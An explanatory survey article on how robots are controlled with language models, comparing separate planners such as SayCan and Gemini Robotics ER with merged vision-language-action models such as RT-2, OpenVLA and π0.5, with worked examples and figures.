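# Robot control and large language models: separate or merged designs, ordinary-language instruction, and how general robot world models become

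## What does a robot's control system do, and where can a language model fit?

A robot's control system is the software and electronics that turn a goal and a stream of sensor readings into movement. It runs in a loop. Cameras, joint sensors and sometimes touch sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, software picks an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. For decades engineers wrote most of that software by hand, one task at a time. In the early 2020s they began using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, at first to turn a typed or spoken request into a list of steps for the older software to carry out. Some robots still keep the language model separate from the control software. Others run on a network that developers made by training a language model further on recordings of robots at work, and general-purpose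 models with no robot-specific training can now issue motion commands themselves.

In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) judge whether a task is complete by its physical effects, such as an object in a new place, rather than by a plausible description or sequence of actions. By this standard, even a well-written plan for moving a plate does not complete the task unless the plate is moved. The standard separates robotics from most uses of language models.

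### An arm, its joints and its gripper

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested several language models on tasks like "put the plate on the stove", using a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The arm, a Franka Panda, has seven joints. Each joint adds one degree of freedom, meaning one independent way the machine can move, so seven numbers fully describe the arm's posture. Legged robots have more, with 12 for the four-legged Unitree Go2 and 29 for the Unitree G1 humanoid in the same study. The device at the tip of the arm, called the end effector, is a gripper in this case.

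For the plate, what counts is where the gripper is and which way it faces. Six numbers cover that, three for position and three for rotation. The motors, however, turn joints. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that starts from a desired gripper pose and works back to joint angles that produce it. A seven-joint arm has one joint more than the six numbers require, and motion-planning lecture notes from WPI, a technical university in Massachusetts, point out that such an arm can hold its hand in a single pose through a continuous range of postures. (A person can do the same: with the palm flat on a table, the elbow still swings.)

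Inverse kinematics gives only the joint configuration the robot should end in. Path planning determines how the robot gets there. *Lab 5*, a handout from a UC Berkeley robotics course, defines it as choosing a joint trajectory between a start and an end configuration that obeys a set of constraints. In a kitchen, one constraint is avoiding the saucepan on the next burner.

### Slow decisions and fast ones

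The job a robot's control system does least often is understanding the request. The system has to work out which object is the plate, whether "the stove" means a burner or any flat part of the top, and what a finished job looks like. Doing this once per request can be enough, with another check whenever a person interrupts or the scene changes. The system then chooses steps: reach for the plate, grip the rim, lift, carry, lower, let go. It makes these decisions every second or every few seconds. Hi Robot, a system reviewed in *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), issues a new sub-instruction about once a second, or when the user interrupts.

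An engineered planner works out the gripper's whole path before each movement. Many newer robots instead use a policy, which the newsletter Construction Physics defines as something that maps inputs (the robot's state, sensor data, instructions) to robot actions. A learned policy usually issues small movements, often in short batches that engineers call action chunks, and takes in new camera images between batches. *Robot Control Stack* (2025) reports that early language-based policies made around 5 decisions a second and that newer ones make up to 50.

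A controller below the policy drives the joints. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), the policy sent a real Franka arm a new target 50 times a second. The controller recomputed motor torques 1,000 times a second, largely from the gap between commanded and measured joint positions.

A robot also needs corrections at that same fast rate when it touches something. If the system estimates the stove top's position three millimetres too low, a stiff arm driving towards its target will press the plate hard into the metal. Controllers deal with this by letting the arm give way a little, as a spring would. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) uses a controller of this type because it makes the robot safer and lets it slide along a surface whose exact position is uncertain.

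A legged robot also has to keep its balance, unlike an arm bolted to a counter. *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure's account of its own system, notes that lifting an object changes the robot's balance and taking a step changes its reach. Figure therefore put a small, fast network for balance and contact underneath the slower layers. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* observed that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts for its main demonstration, so outsiders know less about the system's reliability than about its design.

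*Wrench-ACT* (2026) argues that not every model involved in contact must run a thousand times a second, because the inner loop that sets torques is separate from the outer loop, in which the policy follows slower changes in force. The outer loop can run much more slowly and stay stable, although success at a precise insertion task fell when the policy updated less often.

When something goes wrong, it is rarely obvious which layer is at fault. Gao and colleagues imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. If the same happened with the plate, we would know from the empty gripper that the grasp had failed, but not why. The position estimate may be out of date, the grip may not suit the object, or the movement may have come too late. Gao and colleagues add that the layers' functions can share one model or be spread over several learned and engineered components. Each layer is therefore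 a job, and a designer decides which component does it.

### What text, images and robot recordings teach

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. In doing so, it learns that plates hold food, that stoves get hot and that people lift things before carrying them. A vision-language model also trains on images paired with text, so it can connect the word "plate" with part of an image and describe what lies beside it. Such data mostly lack records of motor commands and their effects. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) write more generally in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* that web data offer broad knowledge of language but no grounding in action.

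Robot data fill part of that gap. They are usually demonstrations, recordings of a person or a remotely operated robot doing the task. In teleoperation, a human steers the robot from a distance while a computer logs the data; *SAIL* (2025) collected its demonstrations this way with a virtual-reality device. *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026) logged the joint positions of the arm and hand, the pose of the hand, several camera views with depth, a cloud of 3D points on the object, and maps of where contact occurred, all ten times a second. A similar log for the plate would show when the fingers met the rim, how far they closed, and whether the plate then moved with the hand. A robot can also learn how an object responds to force by giving it a small push. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe good teleoperated demonstrations as expensive and hard to scale, which is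 a large part of why developers want to reuse knowledge from text and images.

Recordings can also train a world model, which predicts what will happen next from the present state and an action. Some world models predict the next camera image, and others predict quantities such as the position and speed of the plate. Ordinary video is useful for this training. Lee (2026) explains in *RFM*, an article from LG AI Research, that video captures how objects shift, touch and change over time, while a single image gives only a snapshot. A world model cannot move a robot by itself. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) stress in *From World Models to World Action Models* that some other mechanism has to use the predictions to pick an action.

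A world model can also predict well without capturing cause and effect. Suppose that in every recording the gripper closes and the plate rises. A model could learn only that pattern and predict every recording correctly, but if someone buttered the plate's rim, it would still predict that the plate rises. A causal model is a world model that stays correct after an intervention like this one, or after a change in conditions, because it captures what produces what. In this case, friction between finger and rim lifts the plate, and butter removes most of that friction, so the plate should slip.

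### Five ways to move the plate

Designers have given language models anything from no role in the control system to nearly all the decisions above the joint controller. Five arrangements cover most of that range.

Engineered modules can do the whole job without a language model. Genesis World's *Inverse kinematics and motion planning*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, shows the standard steps: solve inverse kinematics for the gripper's target, plan a collision-free path, close the gripper and lift. For the plate, an engineer would add a detector that returns its position, store the stove's position, and write one movement for picking up and another for putting down. The request would then serve only as the name of a program, so a rewording such as "pop that dish on the hob" would not start it.

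A language model can sit above skills like these and choose among them. SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, is the best-known early example. It combines the language model's estimate of which skill fits the request with a learned estimate of which skills the robot can carry out in its current situation. Given the plate request, the model would select "pick up the plate", then "go to the stove", then "put down the plate" from a fixed list. Existing code or policies would move the robot, so the model never produces coordinates. If the list has no skill for gripping a plate, the request fails even if the model interpreted it correctly.

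A vision-language-action model, or VLA, does not need a list of stored skills. Developers make one by training a vision-language model further until it outputs robot actions. Kawaharazuka and colleagues reserve the name for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that pick a stored skill. Given camera images and the instruction "put the plate on the stove", a VLA outputs a short series of movements and repeats the process until the plate is down. Gripping the rim need not be a separate step anywhere in the system.

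A world action model, or WAM, predicts both the robot's actions and what its cameras will show. Developers usually start from a video-generation model, so WAMs are hard to place on a scale of how much a language model is involved. For the plate, a WAM might generate a few frames of the plate rising and moving towards the burner, together with the arm movements that would produce those frames. Zhang and colleagues distinguish WAMs from VLAs by their output, since a VLA typically returns actions without predicted images. The distinction is not strict in practice. Qin and colleagues describe VLAs that learn from future images during training, and a WAM, Fast-WAM, that does not generate predicted images when it runs.

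At the far end, in an arrangement called direct control, a frontier model produces the motion commands itself. Frontier models are the leading general-purpose language models that also take images, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Software called the harness passes the request and the camera images to the model and carries out the commands it returns. Berman and colleagues used commands of seven numbers. In the common format, which *Muninn* (2026) also uses, six of the numbers give a small change in the gripper's position and rotation, and the seventh opens or closes it. The numbers do not correspond to the arm's seven joints. To move the plate, the model sends one command, receives new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and sends the next. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model computed its reply.

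Even when a language model controls a robot directly, conventional software usually runs the fast layers. In GPT-Policy, one of the systems that Qin and colleagues cover, the model specifies gripper poses, and ordinary code fills in the motion between them, solves the inverse kinematics, sets the timing and checks that the arm can physically make the move. The system needs separate checks to determine whether the arm will hit the saucepan and whether the plate has ended up on the stove.

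### Hybrids, and three meanings of "merged"

Many real systems combine these arrangements. Berman and colleagues also ran a "harness with policy" version, in which a VLA proposed each movement and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it. In *DSWAM* (2026), a vision-language planner picks the next subtask and a WAM executes it, but the system can also skip the planner and pass the original request to the WAM unchanged. Qin and colleagues sketch a three-part split for opening a drawer that would suit the plate equally well: a planner decides what to do, a VLA reaches for the object, and an inverse-kinematics solver tracks the movement.

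Hybrids make it hard to say whether a given robot has a "merged" design, because people use the word in at least three senses. One is shared weights, where the same learned numbers in a network serve both language and action. Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 works this way, with a single model that first writes out a subtask as text and then produces the actions. Sharing can also be partial. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) mentions a system, FiS, whose slow and fast halves share only some of their parameters.

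"Merged" can also refer to shared training, where web data and robot data go into the same training run. Google DeepMind did this with RT-2, an influential early VLA. OpenVLA closely follows RT-2's architecture, but its developers trained an existing vision-language model on robot recordings. Language and action therefore share weights in OpenVLA, even though it was trained on the two kinds of data one after the other.

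The loosest sense is a shared interface, through which separate networks exchange messages. In Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, a reasoning model gives a separate action model instructions in ordinary language. According to Qin and colleagues, this approach lets developers replace either part and inspect each call, but the system has to re-establish what the robot is doing and why at every handoff.

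Companies do not always make clear which sense applies. Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system". Figure also says that the system has three parts running at different speeds, that the slow part passes internal signals to the middle one, and that the balance network was trained entirely in simulation. That network shares an interface with the layers above it but was trained separately.

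## How can a separate language model direct a robot's existing skills?

The most cautious way to give a robot a language model is to leave its controllers as they are and let the model choose among them. By 2022 robots had policies for jobs like picking up a can or driving to a counter, and language models could list the steps for cleaning up a spill, but those steps often didn't suit the robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built SayCan to rule out such unsuitable suggestions. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* describes a person who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model may well suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot operate one.

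### A menu with two scores

Each skill on SayCan's menu has a policy that moves the robot, a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how likely the policy is to succeed from the robot's present state. The language model doesn't write its own plan. It scores each description on the menu by how probable that description would be as the next line of a plan for the user's request. The robot then runs the skill with the highest product:

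p(skill is useful, given the instruction) × p(skill succeeds, given the current state)

The multiplication depends on the assumption that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model gave it. Under that assumption, the product is proportional to the chance that running the skill moves the task forward.

Suppose the request is to put the plate on the stove, the robot is standing at the sink, and the plate is on a counter across the room. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

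| Skill | Useful for the request | Likely to succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the plate | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Go to the counter | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 |

The robot drives to the counter first because "pick up the plate" has too low a chance of success from where it is. If SayCan used only the language model's scores, the robot would try to pick up the plate and close its gripper on air. After the drive, SayCan adds "go to the counter" to the plan and scores every skill again. The plate is now in reach, so the chance of picking it up successfully might rise to 0.85, and "pick up the plate" gets the highest score. The cycle ends when SayCan selects "done".

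In practice, the success estimate for a skill did not always describe the policy that carried out the skill. Ahn and colleagues got their best movements from policies that imitated demonstrations, but they took the success estimates from value functions trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error.

### What SayCan achieved in 2022

The team tested SayCan on a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen and in a mock kitchen built to match it, where the skills had been trained. The language model was Google's PaLM. The 101 instructions ranged from "let go of the coke can" to requests that needed more than ten skills in a row, and they involved 15 objects and five locations. Three people judged every plan and every run, and each counted as a success if at least two of them judged it successful.

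In the mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and completed 74% of all instructions. In the real kitchen, it chose a correct sequence for 81% and completed 60%. The change of kitchen affected the robot's movement much more than its planning.

Without the value functions, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, came on instructions that depended on what the robot was already holding or where it stood. When the team removed the language model and fed the full request into a learned policy, the robot completed none of the tasks. That result was a strong argument for a separate planner in 2022, but it is a weak one now because VLAs start out with far more knowledge of language than that policy had.

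The system did worst on requests with many steps, planning 73% correctly and completing 47%. Most of the failures occurred because the language model selected "done" too early, for instance after the robot had fetched only one of two objects. The model also mishandled negation ("bring me a snack that isn't an apple"), although results improved when the team had it write a short explanation before scoring the available skills. These problems were due more to the language models of the time than to the design.

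One flaw in SayCan's design is that its language model gets no feedback on whether a skill worked. After the robot tries to pick up the plate, the software adds "pick up the plate" to the plan whether or not the plate is in the gripper. Ahn and colleagues concede that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high estimated chance of success. Inner Monologue, a follow-up from an overlapping group at Google, supplied feedback as text. A success detector, a model that describes the scene, or a person nearby contributes a line, which the language model uses to plan the next step. If a detector reported that the grasp had failed, the model could order a second attempt. The detector can be wrong, though, and even a correct report of "grasp failed" does not indicate whether the fingers missed the rim or slipped off it.

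### Programs instead of menus

A fixed list of skills is awkward when a request contains a quantity. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of moving a Coke can a bit to the right. A planner like SayCan can write "move a bit right" as a step, but the robot can carry it out only if somebody has already trained a skill for it. In *Code as Policies*, the language model instead writes a short program that moves the gripper to the can, closes the gripper, reads its position, adds ten centimetres to one coordinate, moves the gripper there and opens it.

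The developer writes a prompt that lists the functions the language model's program may call and gives example requests with matching code. Perception functions return facts such as an object's position. Motion functions pick things up, put them down or set a speed. If the program calls a function that does not exist, the system has the model write that one too, and repeats this until nothing is missing. The code replaces vague words with numbers. In one set of examples, "toward the left" became 30 centimetres and "a bit to the right" became 10.

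A program can also contain a loop, such as one from Liang and colleagues that moves a red block five centimetres at a time while the block is to the left of a blue bowl. The loop checks the block's position on every pass without calling the language model again, so the model's slowness doesn't delay the robot once the program is written.

Before running any program, the system rejects code that contains import statements or certain commands for executing further code. This is a sensible software check, but it can't establish that the space ten centimetres to the right is empty. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, calls physical grounding the central bottleneck of this approach, because code is discrete and symbolic while movement is continuous and depends on calibration and contact. Later systems add structure around the program. Code-BT, which *Code as Agent Harness*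 (2026) covers, compiles generated programs into behaviour trees, a standard branching format for robot control, to constrain the robot's execution and let the program change in response to feedback.

### Project Fetch: a language model programs a robot dog

Anthropic tried a looser version of the same idea, in which its language model, Claude, programmed an off-the-shelf robot dog that could already walk on command. In August 2025, the company split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. Their task, described in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), was to make the dog bring back a beach ball. The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller, then their own software, and finally a program meant to find and fetch the ball without a human driver.

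The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half the time. Much of its lead came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed wrong information online, dropped the easiest connection method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot dog, although its program was harder to use. The experiment therefore mostly measured help with software and documentation, and only to a small extent skill in controlling a moving body.

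A command may include little information about the robot's surroundings. In one incident, the team using Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog did as instructed, and an organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* on a second phase in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The comparison leaves out the parts that require a person to use a controller by hand.

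| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that everyone completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks compared, up to detecting the ball | not all completed | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | failed | failed | failed |

A company measured this speed-up on its own product, and each human condition had only one team and one day. But Opus 4.7's results were fairly consistent across three runs, so luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

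The last row matters more for robot control. Opus 4.7 could place the dog behind the ball, as the better human team had done in 2025, but it had poor control when it tried to knock the ball home. People driving the dog by hand managed this with some practice. They saw the ball drift, worked out how the drift related to their last command, and adjusted the next one. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could do the same with more time and supporting software, but they have not shown it.

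### Planners above a learned policy

In SayCan, each skill had a fixed label. In newer systems, the planner often instructs a vision-language-action model (VLA), which accepts freely worded instructions. In Hi Robot, for example, the planner frequently issues sub-instructions for a VLA to carry out. If someone called out "not that burner" while the robot was carrying the plate, the planner could issue a new instruction without restarting the job.

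Google DeepMind still uses separate models for reasoning and action, as it did in Gemini Robotics 1.5. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models as of July 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning) is a vision-language model that talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and tracks progress. Gemini Robotics 2 is the vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot. On-Device 2 is a VLA small enough to run on the robot itself.

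Developers connect ER 2 to a robot by declaring the tools it may call, much as Liang and colleagues listed functions in a prompt. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) gives VLAs and navigation software as examples. In one demonstration, ER 2 used the existing walking and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. ER 2 plans the next step while the current one is still running, which reduces pauses from slow planning.

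The ER model also watches video to judge whether a step has worked, a job that Inner Monologue gave to separate detectors. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy at finding when a key event happens, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough to confirm that a plate is down, but rather late for stopping a pour of coffee. ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time when placing a video frame in one of five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly finished.

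Those figures matter because the robot's skills often fail. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, an Italian trade report on DeepMind's published tests, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts with a two-fingered gripper. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. If failures were independent, the robot would finish about 41% of three-step pick-and-place plans without retries. If the planner detected every failure and could order one retry per step, that would rise to about 81%. A planner that misses failures or reports false ones loses much of that gain.

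The newest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, appeared in November 2026 and replaces the VLA. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says success rates are 30–100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and completion times are 20–30% shorter. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model and next-generation gene prediction*, says the success rate itself is 30% to 100%, which looks like a misreading. Even the largest reported gain, a doubling, would raise the success rate for screwing in a light bulb only to 72%.

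DeepMind's best success rate, 96%, comes from a narrow job. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked car parts out of supply bins and sorted them into trays in the order the line needed. *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the ER model tracked the workflow while the 2.5 model moved the arms and hands. The robots still failed once in every 25 attempts, and UA.News quotes DeepMind's Kanishka Rao as expecting the last 4% to be difficult.

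*CLIFT* (2026) adapts Gemini Robotics On-Device to a humanoid and puts a learned balance controller under the VLA, much as Figure does in Helix 02. The VLA sets target angles for the arms and hands, but for the legs it gives only a walking velocity and a direction to face, so the VLA also relies on existing skills.

### Gains and losses at the handoff

When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM in SayCan with FLAN, an older and smaller language model, and left the robot's skills unchanged, correct plans fell from 84% to 70% and completed tasks from 74% to 61%. The better language model therefore improved the robot without any new robot data. The system that carries out the language model's instructions can also be replaced. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 directing a real VLA, a simulated VLA, and a human steering the robot remotely, and it beat its predecessor in all three cases.

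Replacing the planner does not improve a weak skill. When the SayCan team added drawer skills, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed 33% of them. Ahn and colleagues identify the range and quality of the skills as the system's main bottleneck.

SayCan can also display both scores for every available skill. It chooses based only on those scores, so an engineer can see whether a bad decision came from the language model or from the success estimate. The team attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimate. If a VLA carries out the instructions, the log still records each one accurately, but an engineer can't tell from it why the hand closed two centimetres short of the plate.

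Missing skills are still a problem when the planner directs a vision-language-action model (VLA). SayCan's planner chose from a fixed set of skills, but a planner above a VLA can send any instruction it can phrase, and the VLA will output some movement whether or not it has learned the task. The planner therefore needs a way to estimate whether the robot can do a task, which SayCan got from its value functions. Parada describes a DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that includes tests of whether a model can predict if a task is possible and ask a person for help when the answer is uncertain.

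Words also carry very little geometry. SayCan's language model received no images, only the request and the steps so far. ER 2 does receive images, but it has to describe the scene in words when it instructs the VLA. If a saucepan handle sticks out over the free burner, the instruction "Put the plate on the left burner and avoid the handle" mentions the handle but not its height or reach, so the VLA has to work out both again from its own cameras. Code as Policies passes coordinates, which preserve more of the geometry, but only for objects that a detector can find.

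## How is a language model's knowledge merged into a robot policy?

A VLA avoids the handoff between planner and policy because its developers continue training a vision-language model until it outputs movements itself. But the model starts out producing text, while a robot needs numerical commands. The extra training can also overwrite the knowledge that made the model a good starting point, because it changes the network weights that store that knowledge.

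### Actions as tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) represents robot movements as tokens too. It divides the range of each movement into 256 equal intervals and gives each interval its own token.

Suppose the gripper can move between −0.1 and 0.1 metres along one axis in a single action. Each bin is then 0.2 / 256 metres wide, or about 0.78 millimetres. To find the bin for moving the plate 0.03 metres to the right, the software measures the distance from the bottom of the range and divides by the width of a bin:

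(0.03 + 0.1) / 0.00078125 = 166.4

The movement falls in bin 166, counting from zero. When the model later outputs that token, the software converts it back into a distance. If the software uses the middle of the bin, the gripper moves 0.0301 metres. The rounding error is then at most 0.39 millimetres, which is small enough for handling a plate.

A full RT-2 action has eight such integers. The first marks whether the task is over, and the other seven cover the gripper's movement, rotation and opening. One example from the training data is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". In a symmetric range like the one above, values near 128 mean almost no movement.

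The rest is ordinary language-model training. Each example contains a camera image, a question asking what action the robot should take to do the task, and the string of integers as the answer. The model learns to predict the answer one token at a time. Brohan and colleagues tried this with two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, but PaLM-E did not, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to actions. When the model controls the robot, the software lets it choose only among action tokens, so it can't output a word when a movement is needed.

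OpenVLA, an openly available VLA from 2024, uses nearly the same method. It has 7 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). A visual encoder divides the camera image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. A small network, the projector, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, receives the converted patches followed by the instruction and outputs the seven numbers of a gripper command (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). OpenVLA's bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each movement in the training data (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so a few extreme movements don't make every bin wider.

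### What RT-2 gained over RT-1

RT-1, Google's earlier robot policy, was trained on the same robot data as RT-2 but did not start from a vision-language model. Thirteen robots collected that data over 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials in all, and the table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion parameters) | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion) |
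|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Symbols, such as "push coke can on top of heart" | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Reasoning, including sums, logos and foreign languages | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| Recognising people | 20 | 53 | 43 |

Starting from a vision-language model made no difference on familiar tasks, where RT-1 already had little room to improve. It roughly doubled the success rate with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, and it helped most with instructions that had no counterpart in the robot data. For example, no demonstration had shown a robot placing a can on a heart. The model had learned to recognize hearts from web data and cans from both web and robot data, and it reused a movement it had learned for putting one object near another.

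The larger RT-2 had more than 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web knowledge. Brohan and colleagues isolated that effect better by training a 5-billion-parameter RT-2 in different ways. With random initial weights, it succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar situations. When it started from the pretrained vision-language model and learned from the same robot data, it succeeded in 42%, a gap that size can't explain.

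RT-2 also did better than MOO, which kept the vision-language model separate from the policy. In MOO, the vision-language model finds the requested object and marks it with one coloured pixel, and a policy like RT-1 then controls the robot. MOO succeeded in 35% of the unfamiliar situations. But a single pixel carries very little information, and the planners in Hi Robot and Gemini Robotics pass on far more, so the result is weak evidence about separate designs today.

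RT-2 did not gain any new movements. It performed poorly at grasping objects by a handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In a related set-up, where a robot pushed objects around a table, the robot went to the right object but could not control it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana did not move as intended because the robot pushed it far from its centre of mass. The model's training text covered pens and bananas, but its training data for pushing came from a small set of blocks.

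### Continuous actions by flow matching

Tokens become awkward when a robot needs many precise movements in quick succession. Under RT-2's scheme, a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each would take 350 tokens, which the model has to produce one after another. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, which also developed π0.5, therefore added a separate part to the network in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). This part outputs all the numbers of a chunk together, without bins.

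Their method, flow matching, trains a network to turn random numbers into an action gradually. Let a be an action from a demonstration, ε a set of random numbers (noise) of the same size, and τ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the action and the noise:

a(τ) = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. In between, it moves along a straight line as τ rises, and its velocity is the derivative with respect to τ:

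da(τ)/dτ = a − ε

The network takes the mixture, τ, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions as input and outputs a velocity v. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between v and a − ε, averaged over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ.

When the robot is at work, there is no demonstrated action to aim for. The software draws fresh noise and lets the network's velocity carry it forward in small steps:

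a(τ + δ) = a(τ) + δv

In π0 the step size δ is 0.1, so ten steps lead from noise to a finished chunk. (The π0 paper prints the target velocity as ε − a. Its update rule adds the velocity as τ goes from 0 to 1, which works only with a − ε.)

Suppose one number in a demonstrated action is 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise is −0.4. The velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.1. Starting from −0.4 and adding 0.1 × 1.0 ten times gives 0.6. A trained network has to estimate the velocity from the camera images and the instruction, so the steps end near an action that a demonstrator might have chosen.

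The starting noise lets the robot pick one of several demonstrated actions instead of averaging them. Suppose half the demonstrators carried the plate around the left of a saucepan and half around the right. A network trained with squared error to output one best action would learn the average of the two routes, which goes straight into the pan. With flow matching, the noise and the early steps tip the mixture towards one side, the network's later velocities continue in that direction, and the robot takes one of the two routes. Tokens can also represent such a choice, because a language model can give high probability to two different bins, but they round the actions to those bins, which flow matching avoids.

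Black and colleagues built π0 by adding an "action expert" with 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion. Images and words pass through PaliGemma's weights, while joint positions and noisy actions pass through the action expert's. The two sets of weights interact through attention, the operation by which a network combines information from different parts of its input. The action expert can therefore use what PaliGemma has extracted from the word "plate" and from the image patches that show one, without a written description in between. The software processes the images once, stores the results, and recomputes only the action part at each of the ten denoising steps.

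### π0.5, from camera image to movement

π0.5 uses tokens in one stage of its training and flow matching in the next. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, first trained it to predict everything as tokens, including actions. They used FAST, a compression method that treats each number's course over a chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. FAST rounds the strength of each wave and then shortens recurring patterns, much as image compression does. A smooth reach for a plate needs only a few waves and so takes far fewer than 350 tokens. After 280,000 training steps, the team added an action expert and trained the whole network for another 80,000, now with flow matching as well.

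Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on unusually mixed data. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage came from mobile robots doing housework, the job on which they later tested the model. The rest came from other robots, from web images with captions or questions, and from exercises in naming the next subtask. In the second stage, people also directed the robot with words, choosing each subtask for the model to carry out.

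When controlling a robot, π0.5 receives images from four cameras, one facing forward, one backward and one on each wrist. The visual encoder turns these images into patches. The software rounds the joint angles and other readings from the robot's body and supplies them as text. Given a request such as "put away the dishes", the model then writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate".

The same model then produces the movement, using the forward and wrist images, the body readings and the subtask it has just written. The action expert starts with noise and turns it into an action chunk in ten steps. Each action in the chunk has 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot, which give targets for both arms and grippers, the wheeled base and the height of the torso. Simple controllers below the model follow these targets 50 times a second. Nothing plans a path or checks for collisions, so avoiding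 the saucepan depends entirely on what the model has learned.

The original request plays no part in the second step. In the mathematical description that Black and colleagues give, the action depends on the images, the body readings and the subtask:

p(action, subtask | images, body, request) = p(action | images, body, subtask) × p(subtask | images, body, request)

If somebody asks for the plate "but not by the greasy side" and the model writes only "pick up the plate" as the subtask, the warning is lost. A merged network can therefore lose details when it puts an instruction into words, just as a separate planner and policy can. Its advantage is that the action part also has the camera images, so it doesn't depend on the subtask text for geometry.

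### Forgetting, and how developers limit it

When a network learns a new task, it can lose older abilities that use the same weights, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Robot training can easily cause this because demonstrations contain few objects and few kinds of sentence. OpenVLA's training, for example, scores the model only on its action tokens, so no training example penalises it for gradually losing the word "colander".

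A robot can also learn to ignore words that it still understands. If every demonstration with a plate and a stove ends with the plate on the stove, the model can learn to predict the right movement from the image alone, without needing the instruction. It will then probably put the plate on the stove even when someone asks the robot to put it in the sink.

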